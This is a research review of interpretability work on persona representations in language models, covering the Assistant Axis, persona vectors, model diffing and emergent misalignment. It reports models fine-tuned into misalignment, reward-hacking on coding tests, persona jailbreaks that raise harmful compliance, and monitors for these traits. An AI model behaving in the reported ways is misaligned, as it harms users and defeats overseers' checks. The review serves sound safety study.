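In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open models can play: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. Each model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, giving 1,200 responses per role. The questions invited different answers from different characters. One, for example, was how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

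A second model then classified each response as fully playing the role, playing it while admitting to being an AI, or not playing it. Lu and colleagues grouped the full and partial performances separately and dropped any group with fewer than ten responses. For each remaining group, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over every token of every response to get a role vector. Since each average covers many questions, the subject matter largely cancels out, and the vector reflects what the answers in that role have in common.

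This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Lu and colleagues subtracted the overall mean and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction of next most variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles in Gemma, compared with the first 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. That is few for a space with thousands of dimensions, but these figures describe averages. In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the responses' subject matter and sentence structure.

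The first component was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, the second seems to run from collective beings, such as swarms, to individuals, but in Gemma it seems to run from informal to systematic characters.

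Lu and colleagues also collected 1,200 responses from each model in its default persona and located their average on this map. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles on a component, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the others they checked. So the main difference between characters inside these models is roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

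That suggested a simpler way to find the direction. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default persona minus the average of the $R$ role vectors from full performances:

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar a_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar a_r$$

At the middle layer of each model, its direction was close to that of the first component but not identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.71. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.)

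The axis seems to reflect both the speaker's identity and the style of the prose. It is computed from activations averaged over response tokens, and a ghost's answers are full of ghostly language, so the axis could be separating plain exposition from theatrical writing without representing a speaker. Steering gives partial evidence that it also captures identity. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model from Tongyi Lab. After a moderate push away from the assistant, it introduced itself in plain prose as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes produced mystical, poetic language, especially in Llama and Gemma.

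### A loose tether

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of this space but holds it there only loosely. Part of their evidence comes from simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. All three models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them on whether they were conscious.

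Distance from the assistant was also related to compliance with harmful requests. In another test, Qwen answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request. Its position on the axis after the first answer correlated moderately with how often it complied (between 0.39 and 0.52). The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, but does little to distinguish which character it has adopted. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, yet demons complied more.

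"Drift" may be a misleading word for this movement. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. These figures fit a model that adopts whatever voice the last message calls for at least as well as one that gradually loses its character. The movement can also reverse. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of insider information, and it answered one unethical question after another. Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's usual range after the user asked for some practical explanations. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the samples.

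So models are only weakly anchored to their default persona, though the anchoring has some effect. None of these experiments trained a trait into a model, but if one message can move a model this far, a small lasting change to the weights could plausibly shift its default persona.

### Personas before post-training

According to the persona selection model, fine-tuning selects characters that a model learned in pretraining. If so, the map should exist in the base model too. To test this, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the chat version's responses, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model.

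Both versions were reading the same text, which makes a close match more likely. The result shows that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them, but not that it would write them unprompted or favour one over another. Lu and colleagues also added the axis from chat models to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while those models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. A base model has no assistant persona, so the axis appears to have begun as a direction for helpful people and become associated with AI later.

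*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* dates the origin of some directions more precisely. The researchers extracted directions for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, and found that early directions still steer the finished chat model. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked, for example, what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They could extract usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may form even earlier. The malice direction steered at close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely become steerable by the end of pretraining.

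The earliest directions seem to be rough versions of the final ones. The paper describes them as one direction persisting through training, which is a little stronger than the geometry supports. Their cosine similarity with the final directions was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. This is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space this large would typically have a similarity of around 0.02. Pushing the activations along an early direction also moves them about 0.3 times as far along the final one, which may be enough for steering.

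Most of the results held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but malice directions taken from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished Apertus chat model. This exception matters because malice is the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment.

The researchers also checked whether the malice directions captured only wording. They extracted directions from character descriptions, dialogue and stories, and tested each on all three kinds of text. Steering with any of them raised the average malice score across the three kinds from 1.6 out of 100 to between 11 and 15. A direction that captured only the phrasing of one format should not have transferred like this. The model therefore has a concept of malice that fine-tuning could act on, although this test does not show whether a particular fine-tuned model uses it.

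### Where personas separate and what they share

The high-level hypothesis predicts that personas matter most in the middle layers. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, appear to contradict it. They gave three 32-layer chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, short statements by people with particular personalities, ethical views or politics. Each of the 14 personas had 300 statements that fitted it and 300 that didn't. In the activations at the last token of each statement, the two sets separated widely only in the final third of the layers, and most clearly in the last layer.

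They then looked for the numbers in Llama's last layer that responded most distinctively to each persona. The ethical personas, including moral nihilism and utilitarianism, shared 17.6% of the layer's 4,096 numbers. Each political persona had between 2.1% and 5.5% that were unique to it.

However, these models were reading statements, not speaking in a persona. "I am quiet and don't socialize much" describes an introvert, and a model can represent that description without adopting that persona. The late layers at the last token also prepare the next word, which differs between statements. A wide gap between activations there could therefore come from the model's choice of wording, or from a persona it had inferred much earlier. Cintas and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

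Interventions in late layers can be effective. Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which limits how far activations can move from the assistant persona, and found that it worked best in blocks of layers that began about 70% of the way through the model.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to break personas into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features correspond to something recognisable, such as animals or a formal tone. The paper applies this method to Gemma-3-4B, a chat model with 34 layers, in three situations: answering emotional messages as the default assistant, answering them as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called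 Poppy), and writing a story.

Most features that respond in such a comparison carry little information about the speaker. Danilov and colleagues removed those that appeared only occasionally and those that were equally active everywhere. They also reworded the prompts (for instance, replacing "You are" with "Respond as") and discarded features at the boundary between turns that responded only to the original wording. Together with a steering test, these filters cut the features at layer 9 from 11,755 to 108. The table shows how many of the remaining features were substantially active in both members of each pair.

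| Layer | Assistant and roleplay | Roleplay and story | Assistant and story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 7 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 14 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 7 | 4 |

Danilov and colleagues infer that a roleplay persona keeps a core of the assistant's features and adds its own, while a character in a story lacks that core. The number of added features grows with depth. Tone features rose from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17. Features for concepts such as teaching or animals rose from 2 to 24 over the same layers, then to 42 at layer 22. This could help explain why Cintas and colleagues found that personas separate in late layers, since characters built on a shared base would differ more as each gained its own features.

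Some of the overlap came from how the comparison was set up. Many of the assistant and roleplay prompts were identical apart from the system prompt, while the story prompts were completely different. The model was also replying to somebody in the assistant and roleplay prompts but not in the stories. Steering provides better evidence for the core. Four features at layer 9, when steered, made the model step out of a character and comment, as an assistant, on how it would play the part. Three of them did so even after the character had spoken. But features that bring out the assistant in this way were rare, with 8 at layer 9, 5 at layer 17 and 2 at layer 22.

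Fine-tuned characters may be built in the same way. That would fit the Thor persona, which kept its name while refusing every overtly harmful request, but nobody has examined Thor's features.

### A marker that did not change refusals

*Who Do You Think You Are?* (2026), Danilo Canivel's project for an AI safety course, provides evidence for a shallow trace. Canivel investigated whether a model represents the company that owns it and whether that representation affects its behaviour.

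The first experiments used only prompts. Canivel told Gemma-2-9B, a chat model with 42 layers, that it was Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, or gave it no company. According to the project's documentation, *Corporate Identity Awareness & KPI-Driven Behavior in LLMs* (2026), a probe at the first token of the response distinguished the identities perfectly. So did a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, because the company's name was in the prompt. The probe's perfect score is therefore not evidence that the model had formed a concept of its owner.

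Canivel then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on descriptions of fictional companies. SafeFirst depended on its reputation for safety, TokenMax charged by the token, OpenCommons promoted open source, and SearchPlus sold advertising. Canivel trained each copy with a rank-4 LoRA on 100 examples, none of which contained instructions on how to behave, and then tested the copies without a system prompt on 30 borderline requests.

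| Model | Refusals out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma-2-9B | 18 |
| OpenCommons | 19 |
| TokenMax | 19 |
| SearchPlus | 22 |
| CautionCorp (added later) | 25 |
| SafeFirst | 26 |

Canivel concluded that a direction at layer 3 marks which training a model has had but does not drive its refusals. A probe at that layer identified, with 100% accuracy on held-out data, which of five fine-tuned models had produced an activation. This seemed to support the initial impression that SafeFirst's model had inferred that caution was good for business. But when Canivel steered the original model along the direction at seven strengths, from −2 to +2, the model refused 18 of the 30 requests every time.

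The CautionCorp result further weakened the original explanation. CautionCorp was a logistics company with no special interest in safety, but Canivel wrote its documents in the same careful style as SafeFirst's, and its model refused almost as often. On the front page of the repository, *technical ai safety*, Canivel now attributes the refusals to the training text's register, or writing style. The TokenMax result also suggests that style matters, since refusals fell from 22 to 19 when Canivel replaced faulty short answers in the training data with long ones. In small-data LoRA training on three other models, Zhang (2026) also found in *Beyond Creed* that the way safety examples are written may matter more than whether they mention identity.

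How the models describe themselves also suggests that the change is shallow. The TokenMax model described itself as trained by TokenMax when it had its system prompt, but as Gemma from Google DeepMind when it didn't. Without their system prompts, none of the company models promoted their own companies.

This evidence reasonably suggests that light fine-tuning can leave a habit of style and a recognisable mark without a new sense of self. It is doubtful how widely the finding applies, partly because fifteen updates on 100 examples may be too few to establish a new persona. The rank also made a large difference. SafeFirst's refusal rate was 87% at rank 4, 53% at rank 16 and 10% at rank 32. A replication on Qwen2.5-7B went in the same direction as the rank-4 result, but refusals rose only from 3% to 10% for SafeFirst and to 13% for CautionCorp.

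The refusal counts are also small, so a single request changes the refusal rate by more than three percentage points. Canivel gives p-values of 0.020 for SafeFirst against the original model and 0.036 for SafeFirst against OpenCommons. Recalculating them from the counts shows they come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double them to about 0.04 and 0.07, and neither figure is corrected for the number of companies compared. Canivel identified refusals by keywords and had not yet checked the labels against human judgement, which matters because style is the leading explanation.

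The probe's perfect accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that it detects anything about the company. Fine-tuned copies of a model have different weights, so they produce slightly different activations even for identical text. If each adapter adds its own nearly constant vector, a probe can recognise the adapter from that vector alone. Two adapters trained on the same SafeFirst documents from different random starting points might be just as easy to tell apart. Testing such a pair would show whether the probe had learned to detect the company or only the adapter.

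Canivel's text baseline can't rule this out, because it uses only word counts. A classifier guessing among five models should be right about 20% of the time, but this one scored 0% on the held-out data. The models may have given near-identical answers. If the training data contained the same answer from the other four models, the classifier would have learned to credit it to one of them and would always be wrong about the fifth. In cross-validation, which repeats the test on different splits of the data, it scored 18%. That figure is more useful, and it suggests that word counts alone don't distinguish the models.

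The steering result has the most important gap, because Canivel steered only the original model, which lacks the changes that fine-tuning made to later layers. Those changes might make SafeFirst's model respond to the direction. Layer 3 is also an unpromising place to steer. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with 65% to 88% accuracy at layers 0 to 2, yet steering there either did nothing or had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering along the refusal direction at layer 13 removed the refusals. Steering can therefore fail at an early layer even when it strongly controls the same behaviour at a later one. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also identified directions in Gemma-2-9B that affect the vocabulary of its refusals, so that model is not generally hard to steer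 in this respect.

Canivel attributes the change in refusals to adjustments spread over many layers, based on the finding that one direction in one layer had no effect. That explanation may be right, but many other single directions remain untested.

### A readable property may not be a used one

A probe looks for whatever separates its classes most reliably. The later layers of the model may depend on something else entirely.

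Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is always 10 in SafeFirst's model and 0 in the original. The second averages 1 in SafeFirst's model and 0 in the original, but varies by about 2 from question to question. Only the second affects refusals. A probe trained to tell the two models apart will rely on the first coordinate because it separates them perfectly, but steering along that coordinate won't change refusals.

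Taking the difference between the two averages helps only a little. The difference is (10, 1), which has a length of about 10.05, so adding a vector of length 2 in this direction moves the second coordinate by 0.2, a fifth of the shift that fine-tuning caused. Refusals would barely change, and a researcher with 30 test questions could easily conclude that the direction had no effect.

Controls can narrow down the explanations for both kinds of result. A text baseline shows whether a probe's result could be matched using the words alone, and rewording the prompts, as Danilov and colleagues did, shows whether a feature depends on a particular phrase. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by chance. In Canivel's data, the 95th percentile score for probes trained on shuffled labels was 30%, so chance doesn't explain the perfect score. A style-matched company such as CautionCorp is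 harder to devise but more informative, because it separates two explanations that both predict more refusals.

Steering results need to be compared with pushes in random directions, because any large enough push changes what a model writes. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) made this comparison in a study of how models choose between contradictory documents. In Gemma, steering changed the model's choice in 28 of 960 cases, while random pushes of the same size changed it in 2 of 960. The text of the answer changed in 83 cases with the chosen direction and in 39 with random ones, so nearly half of those changes could have come from any push. The paper counts the result as causal support for a small effect. A probe could read a second property in Gemma, but the paper does not claim that steering controls it.

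Before concluding that a direction does nothing, a researcher should show that the same method, at the same layer and strength, can change refusals with some other direction. For SafeFirst, the most direct test would be to ablate the layer-3 direction in the fine-tuned model itself. If refusals fell from 26 towards the original 18, the direction would be part of what makes the model cautious. If they stayed at 26, Canivel's conclusion would hold for the fine-tuned model, which is the one it is meant to describe.

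## Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

In model diffing, researchers run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then try to work out what the difference represents and whether adding or removing it changes behaviour. This goes further than a probe, which can tell SafeFirst's model from the original without finding anything that affects its refusals.

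The difference in activations is a list of thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. Some researchers translate it into recognisable features, while others use the whole difference as a steering vector.

### A dictionary for activations

The usual tool for translation is the sparse autoencoder, which Danilov and colleagues also used. It rebuilds each activation vector $h$ from its dictionary of features:

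$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is at this token, and $c$ is a constant. OpenAI's version had 2.1 million features and could use 64 of them per token. Because of this limit, it rebuilds activations most accurately when its directions represent things that recur in text, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Researchers name the features after training by reading the passages that activate them most, so a feature's name is an interpretation.

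### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on the GPT-4o models they had made misaligned by fine-tuning on bad advice and insecure code. They trained the autoencoder on the base model, using middle-layer activations from about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then left its dictionary unchanged.

Next they ran the chat model on their 44 evaluation prompts before and after each fine-tuning, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the features by the result. A feature's number is its rank, so #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

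A feature's activation can rise after fine-tuning without affecting behaviour, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment at a fixed strength. For each of these, they found the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and selected the ten features that caused the most misalignment at that strength. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models' activations made the models behave better.

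None of the nine features that rose more than #10 is among the final ten, but #573 is. Evidently, much of what fine-tuning changes has little to do with misbehaviour, so a researcher who relied on the ranking alone would have studied the wrong features.

### The "toxic persona"

The strongest of the ten was #10, which the OpenAI team called the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as two German airmen from the Second World War joking about firing at mansions. In chat data, it activated on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules).

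Some jailbreaks tell the model to become an unrestricted character, while others use a different pretext, such as historical research. The feature was more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of the other kind about 93% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the feature tracks a type of speaker and not just harmful subject matter, although another model labeled which jailbreaks involved a persona.

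When Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, it answered like a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, it proposed one built on controlling people through fear. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

The average increase in the feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Activations on a single evaluation prompt were enough to classify the models accurately, though unrelated prompts worked less well. The ranking was based partly on some of these models, so the perfect separation is not an entirely independent test.

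The feature also became more active in models that scored zero for misalignment on the behavioural tests. This happened when only 5% of the training data was bad, and in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tasks. The OpenAI team suggests using such features as an early warning. Estimating their false-alarm rate would require testing a wider range of harmless fine-tunes.

### Why an old feature matters

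The autoencoder had learned the toxic persona feature before GPT-4o was trained as a chat model, and so before it was fine-tuned on bad car advice. This fine-tuning then increased the activation of a feature that already responded to cruel airmen and jailbreaks. The high-level hypothesis predicts this reuse, which a bias towards the vocabulary of bad car advice would not explain.

Another experiment suggests why training would raise this feature's activation. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with #10, without changing any weights, and measured its loss, or prediction error, on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Since turning the feature up helps the model predict bad advice, gradient descent on that advice would tend to turn it up. In the earlier toy example, this corresponds to training giving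 more weight to the speaker who is more likely to give bad answers.

Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mixture of personas, not just the toxic one, and some of them are closer to a genre than to a person. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction, and others concern understatement and scathing reviews. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the one for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with the sarcasm and satire feature could produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

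The dictionary also covered only the middle layer, so the analysis would have missed any separate, low-level bias on word choice that fine-tuning added near the output. The result is still good evidence that a high-level change took place.

### What an old dictionary can miss

An autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can represent a change only with the features it already has. Suppose its dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and fine-tuning shifts activations by (3, 0, 4). The first feature rises by 3. The remaining 4 lies along a direction missing from the dictionary, so it ends up in the reconstruction error. The features therefore capture only 9/25, or 36%, of the change's squared length. A researcher who sees the first feature rise may conclude that fine-tuning only strengthened existing features.

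Steering protects against only part of this mistake, because it showed that the old features were enough to cause misalignment but not that they made up the whole change. Wang and colleagues say that studying longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from both models. Each feature has a single activity level but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's direction is long in the fine-tuned model and close to zero in the original, the feature may represent something that fine-tuning added. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning. These effects are small and rare, so a crosscoder reduces its error more by using its limited number of features for common patterns that both models share.

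Their version adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

$h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{ft}}$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, each $W$ matrix holds one model's directions, and $z_\Delta$ contains the activity of features outside the shared part of the dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also reserves part of the dictionary for each model, which lets it compare models with different architectures.

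Kassem and colleagues tested ten fine-tuned models and found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten, compared with six for the best older crosscoder. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, their method found no new features, which suggests that it doesn't produce false positives.

In models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the method found one feature that controlled misalignment and another that controlled refusal. Adding the misalignment feature to the original model made it misbehave too. So the original model could already act on this direction, even though the dictionary had room for new features.

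However, producing a behaviour by steering the original model doesn't establish that the model already had the concept. Kassem and colleagues also studied a model trained on the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected the claim but endorsed it when they added the feature they had found, though it surely didn't hold that belief beforehand. Steering therefore shows only that the original model's later layers can turn the added feature into the behaviour.

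The result was different for a model that had acquired a preference for cats through fine-tuning on number sequences. Steering the original model with the corresponding feature made it express fondness for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, but no special preference for cats. The general fondness may already have been available in the original model, while the preference for cats depended on something else that fine-tuning had changed.

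Crosscoders can also make an effect that comes partly from training the dictionary look like a property of the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a toy model in which researchers knew which factors the two networks shared. With 700 factors and 1,024 dictionary entries, features exclusive to one network seemed to differ in kind from shared ones. With 450 factors and 4,096 entries, that difference disappeared.

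### Traces on unrelated text

Researchers can also subtract one model's activations from the other's and study the difference directly, without using a dictionary to decompose it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Their training data included false facts, bad advice, a word-guessing game and the number sequences that produce a preference for cats.

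They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens, at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{base}}_{j,n}\right)$$

Minder and colleagues converted these averages into words. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data, even though the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning and five tokens barely establish a subject. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Steering with the difference also made the models produce content related to their training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee".

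Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. When the agent could ask five questions, it identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences identified 39%.

In these examples, the offset mostly reflects subject matter and format. It also reflects some attitude, since the financial model, when steered, went beyond talking about stocks and proposed tripling the risk. But from the differences alone, the agent identified bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models. Someone examining the offset is more likely to learn that a model was trained on finance than that it became malicious.

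The offset also looks like overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training set. For example, if every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by representing cakes all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

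Mixing in unrelated documents substantially weakened the trace, even at one for every ten fine-tuning documents, but it also made some models learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The trace would therefore probably be much harder to read in a branded assistant trained on varied conversations than in these narrowly fine-tuned experimental models.

### Fine-tuning as a constant push

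Averaging produces a single vector even if fine-tuning shifts every token differently. Wang and colleagues, who studied Gemma 3 12B (not the Wang at OpenAI), found more direct evidence of a constant shift: a single-layer LoRA added vectors along nearly the same line at almost every token they compared. To test whether that line explained the behaviour, they extracted it from the adapter and used it as a steering vector.

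In one task, the model was given inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as $f(x) = 3x + 2$, and later had to describe the function. At early layers the extracted vector matched the LoRA, although its results varied more and it generalised less well. This suggests that much, but not all, of the adapter's effect came from the constant direction.

For the model trained to always choose the safe option, the researchers looked for the words whose output vectors were closest to the extracted direction. The top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, along with the apparently unrelated "clarinet". The training scenarios varied and did not label which option was risky, so the direction seems to encode a disposition rather than subject matter, which dominated Minder and colleagues' examples. The directions for the function and location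 tasks had no similarly readable words near them.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* uses the working assumption that a trait must already exist in the model if one added vector can produce it. Kassem and colleagues' oven example is a reason to be careful with this assumption. A constant offset could also be quite shallow. *One Offset, Many Models* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to make decisions, notes that an offset could in principle be no more than a correction to the model's outputs.

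The size of the push can also vary. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined models trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game. Fine-tuning had moved their activations roughly three to five times further on prompts about the game than on neutral ones. The push could still be in the same direction on both kinds of prompt, since even a rank-1 adapter's push varies in size with the input, but the sizes alone can't show whether it is.

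Even a constant push would change behaviour more on some prompts than on others. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3 to the log odds of a bad answer. A prompt that starts at −1 goes from a 27% chance of a bad answer to 88%, while one that starts at −6 goes from 0.2% to about 5%. This might help explain why Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how badly a fine-tuned model would answer particular prompts from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They also found moderate to high similarity between the shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts, as expected if much of the push carries over.

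### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If fine-tuning strengthens the same concept of a bad speaker each time, models trained on different bad data should shift in similar directions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found such similarity in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They averaged a misaligned model's activations on its misaligned answers and subtracted the average on its aligned answers. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and ablating it from several misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

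Part of this agreement may come from the method. Any two fine-tunes of the same model represent text in similar ways, so the contrast between malicious and harmless answers could look similar in both even if training had changed them differently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) use a similar contrast on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B and warn that their directions may also encode the content or style of the responses. Ablating the direction across models is better evidence, because it shows that the models depend on it.

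In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement holds beyond advice datasets. They extracted directions in the same way from models trained on insecure code, unpopular aesthetic preferences (which can also cause emergent misalignment), and advice rewritten as code.

| Original model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
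| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Rewriting the same aesthetic preferences as code lowered the similarity from 0.80 to −0.12, so the direction depends heavily on format. Changing the format also roughly halved misalignment on average, which may have left fewer bad answers from the code-format models for estimating a direction.

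Two directions with low cosine similarity may still have the same effect. In the Gemma experiments, vectors trained for the same function from different random starting points also pointed in quite different directions. But Li and colleagues also tested the effects of swapping directions between models. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction cut this to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. This is strong evidence that no single direction controls every case of emergent misalignment.

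Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models misbehaved more on prompts whose activations before fine-tuning had been closer to those of the training data (average correlation between distance and misbehaviour −0.73). Models that were only instructed to be evil did not show this pattern on average.

This is evidence against a persona that takes over equally on all prompts. It is weaker evidence against the mixture picture, in which the weight on each speaker, $p(z \mid x)$, depends on the prompt. The contrast with prompting also doesn't hold in every model. In Olmo, the correlation was nearly the same for the model told to be evil (−0.66) and the fine-tuned one (−0.65).

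Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured convergence without relying on a contrast between good and bad answers. Nadaf compared the size and direction of the activation shifts that fine-tuning produced in three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of agreement, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. All three models were trained on bad advice, so the result confirms the agreement that Li and colleagues also found among such models, but it doesn't establish whether models trained on code shift in the same way.

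Nadaf also looked for a shared persona representation in the original model. The model read the same responses twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after one describing a careful speaker. Differences in activations over the responses therefore couldn't come from the responses' wording or subject, although they could reflect the wording of the system prompts. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code, and found a small set of directions that the domains largely shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, this set overlapped a comparable set for style by 0.18 and one for topic by 0.10, so it was mostly distinct from both, with some style mixed in. The set also had a cosine similarity of about 0.57 with the direction of the default assistant, so it may partly represent distance from the assistant rather than recklessness.

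Removing this set of directions from an already misaligned model while it ran eliminated 36% of its misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while removing random directions had almost no effect. Nadaf could not tell whether the other 64% came from different representations or survived because the intervention was too weak. By contrast, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, and found that the behaviour itself was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

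## Which layers and token positions carry a trained trait

Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations at many layers and token positions. To find out which of these changes a trait depends on, researchers can undo some of them while the model runs. They give the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning. At one layer and a few token positions, they replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, then let the fine-tuned model continue. If the trait appears less often, it depended on the activations they replaced. This method is called reverse activation patching, and one way to express its effect is

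$$\text{share removed} = \frac{r_{\text{trained}} - r_{\text{patched}}}{r_{\text{trained}} - r_{\text{original}}}$$

where $r$ is how often each model shows the trait. In one model trained to cheat on coding tests, for example, a patch at layer 16 lowered the rate of cheating from 72% to 46%. If the original model never cheated, the patch removed 26/72, or 36%, of the trained effect.

### When a trait stays with its training prompt

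In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues ask why some traits stay tied to the system prompt used in training while others spread to every prompt. They propose that the default persona influences a model's behaviour even under prompts that ask for another character. Training under a prompt that evokes a character close to the default would change this shared persona, so the trait would spread, whereas training with a more distant character would mostly change something local to that prompt.

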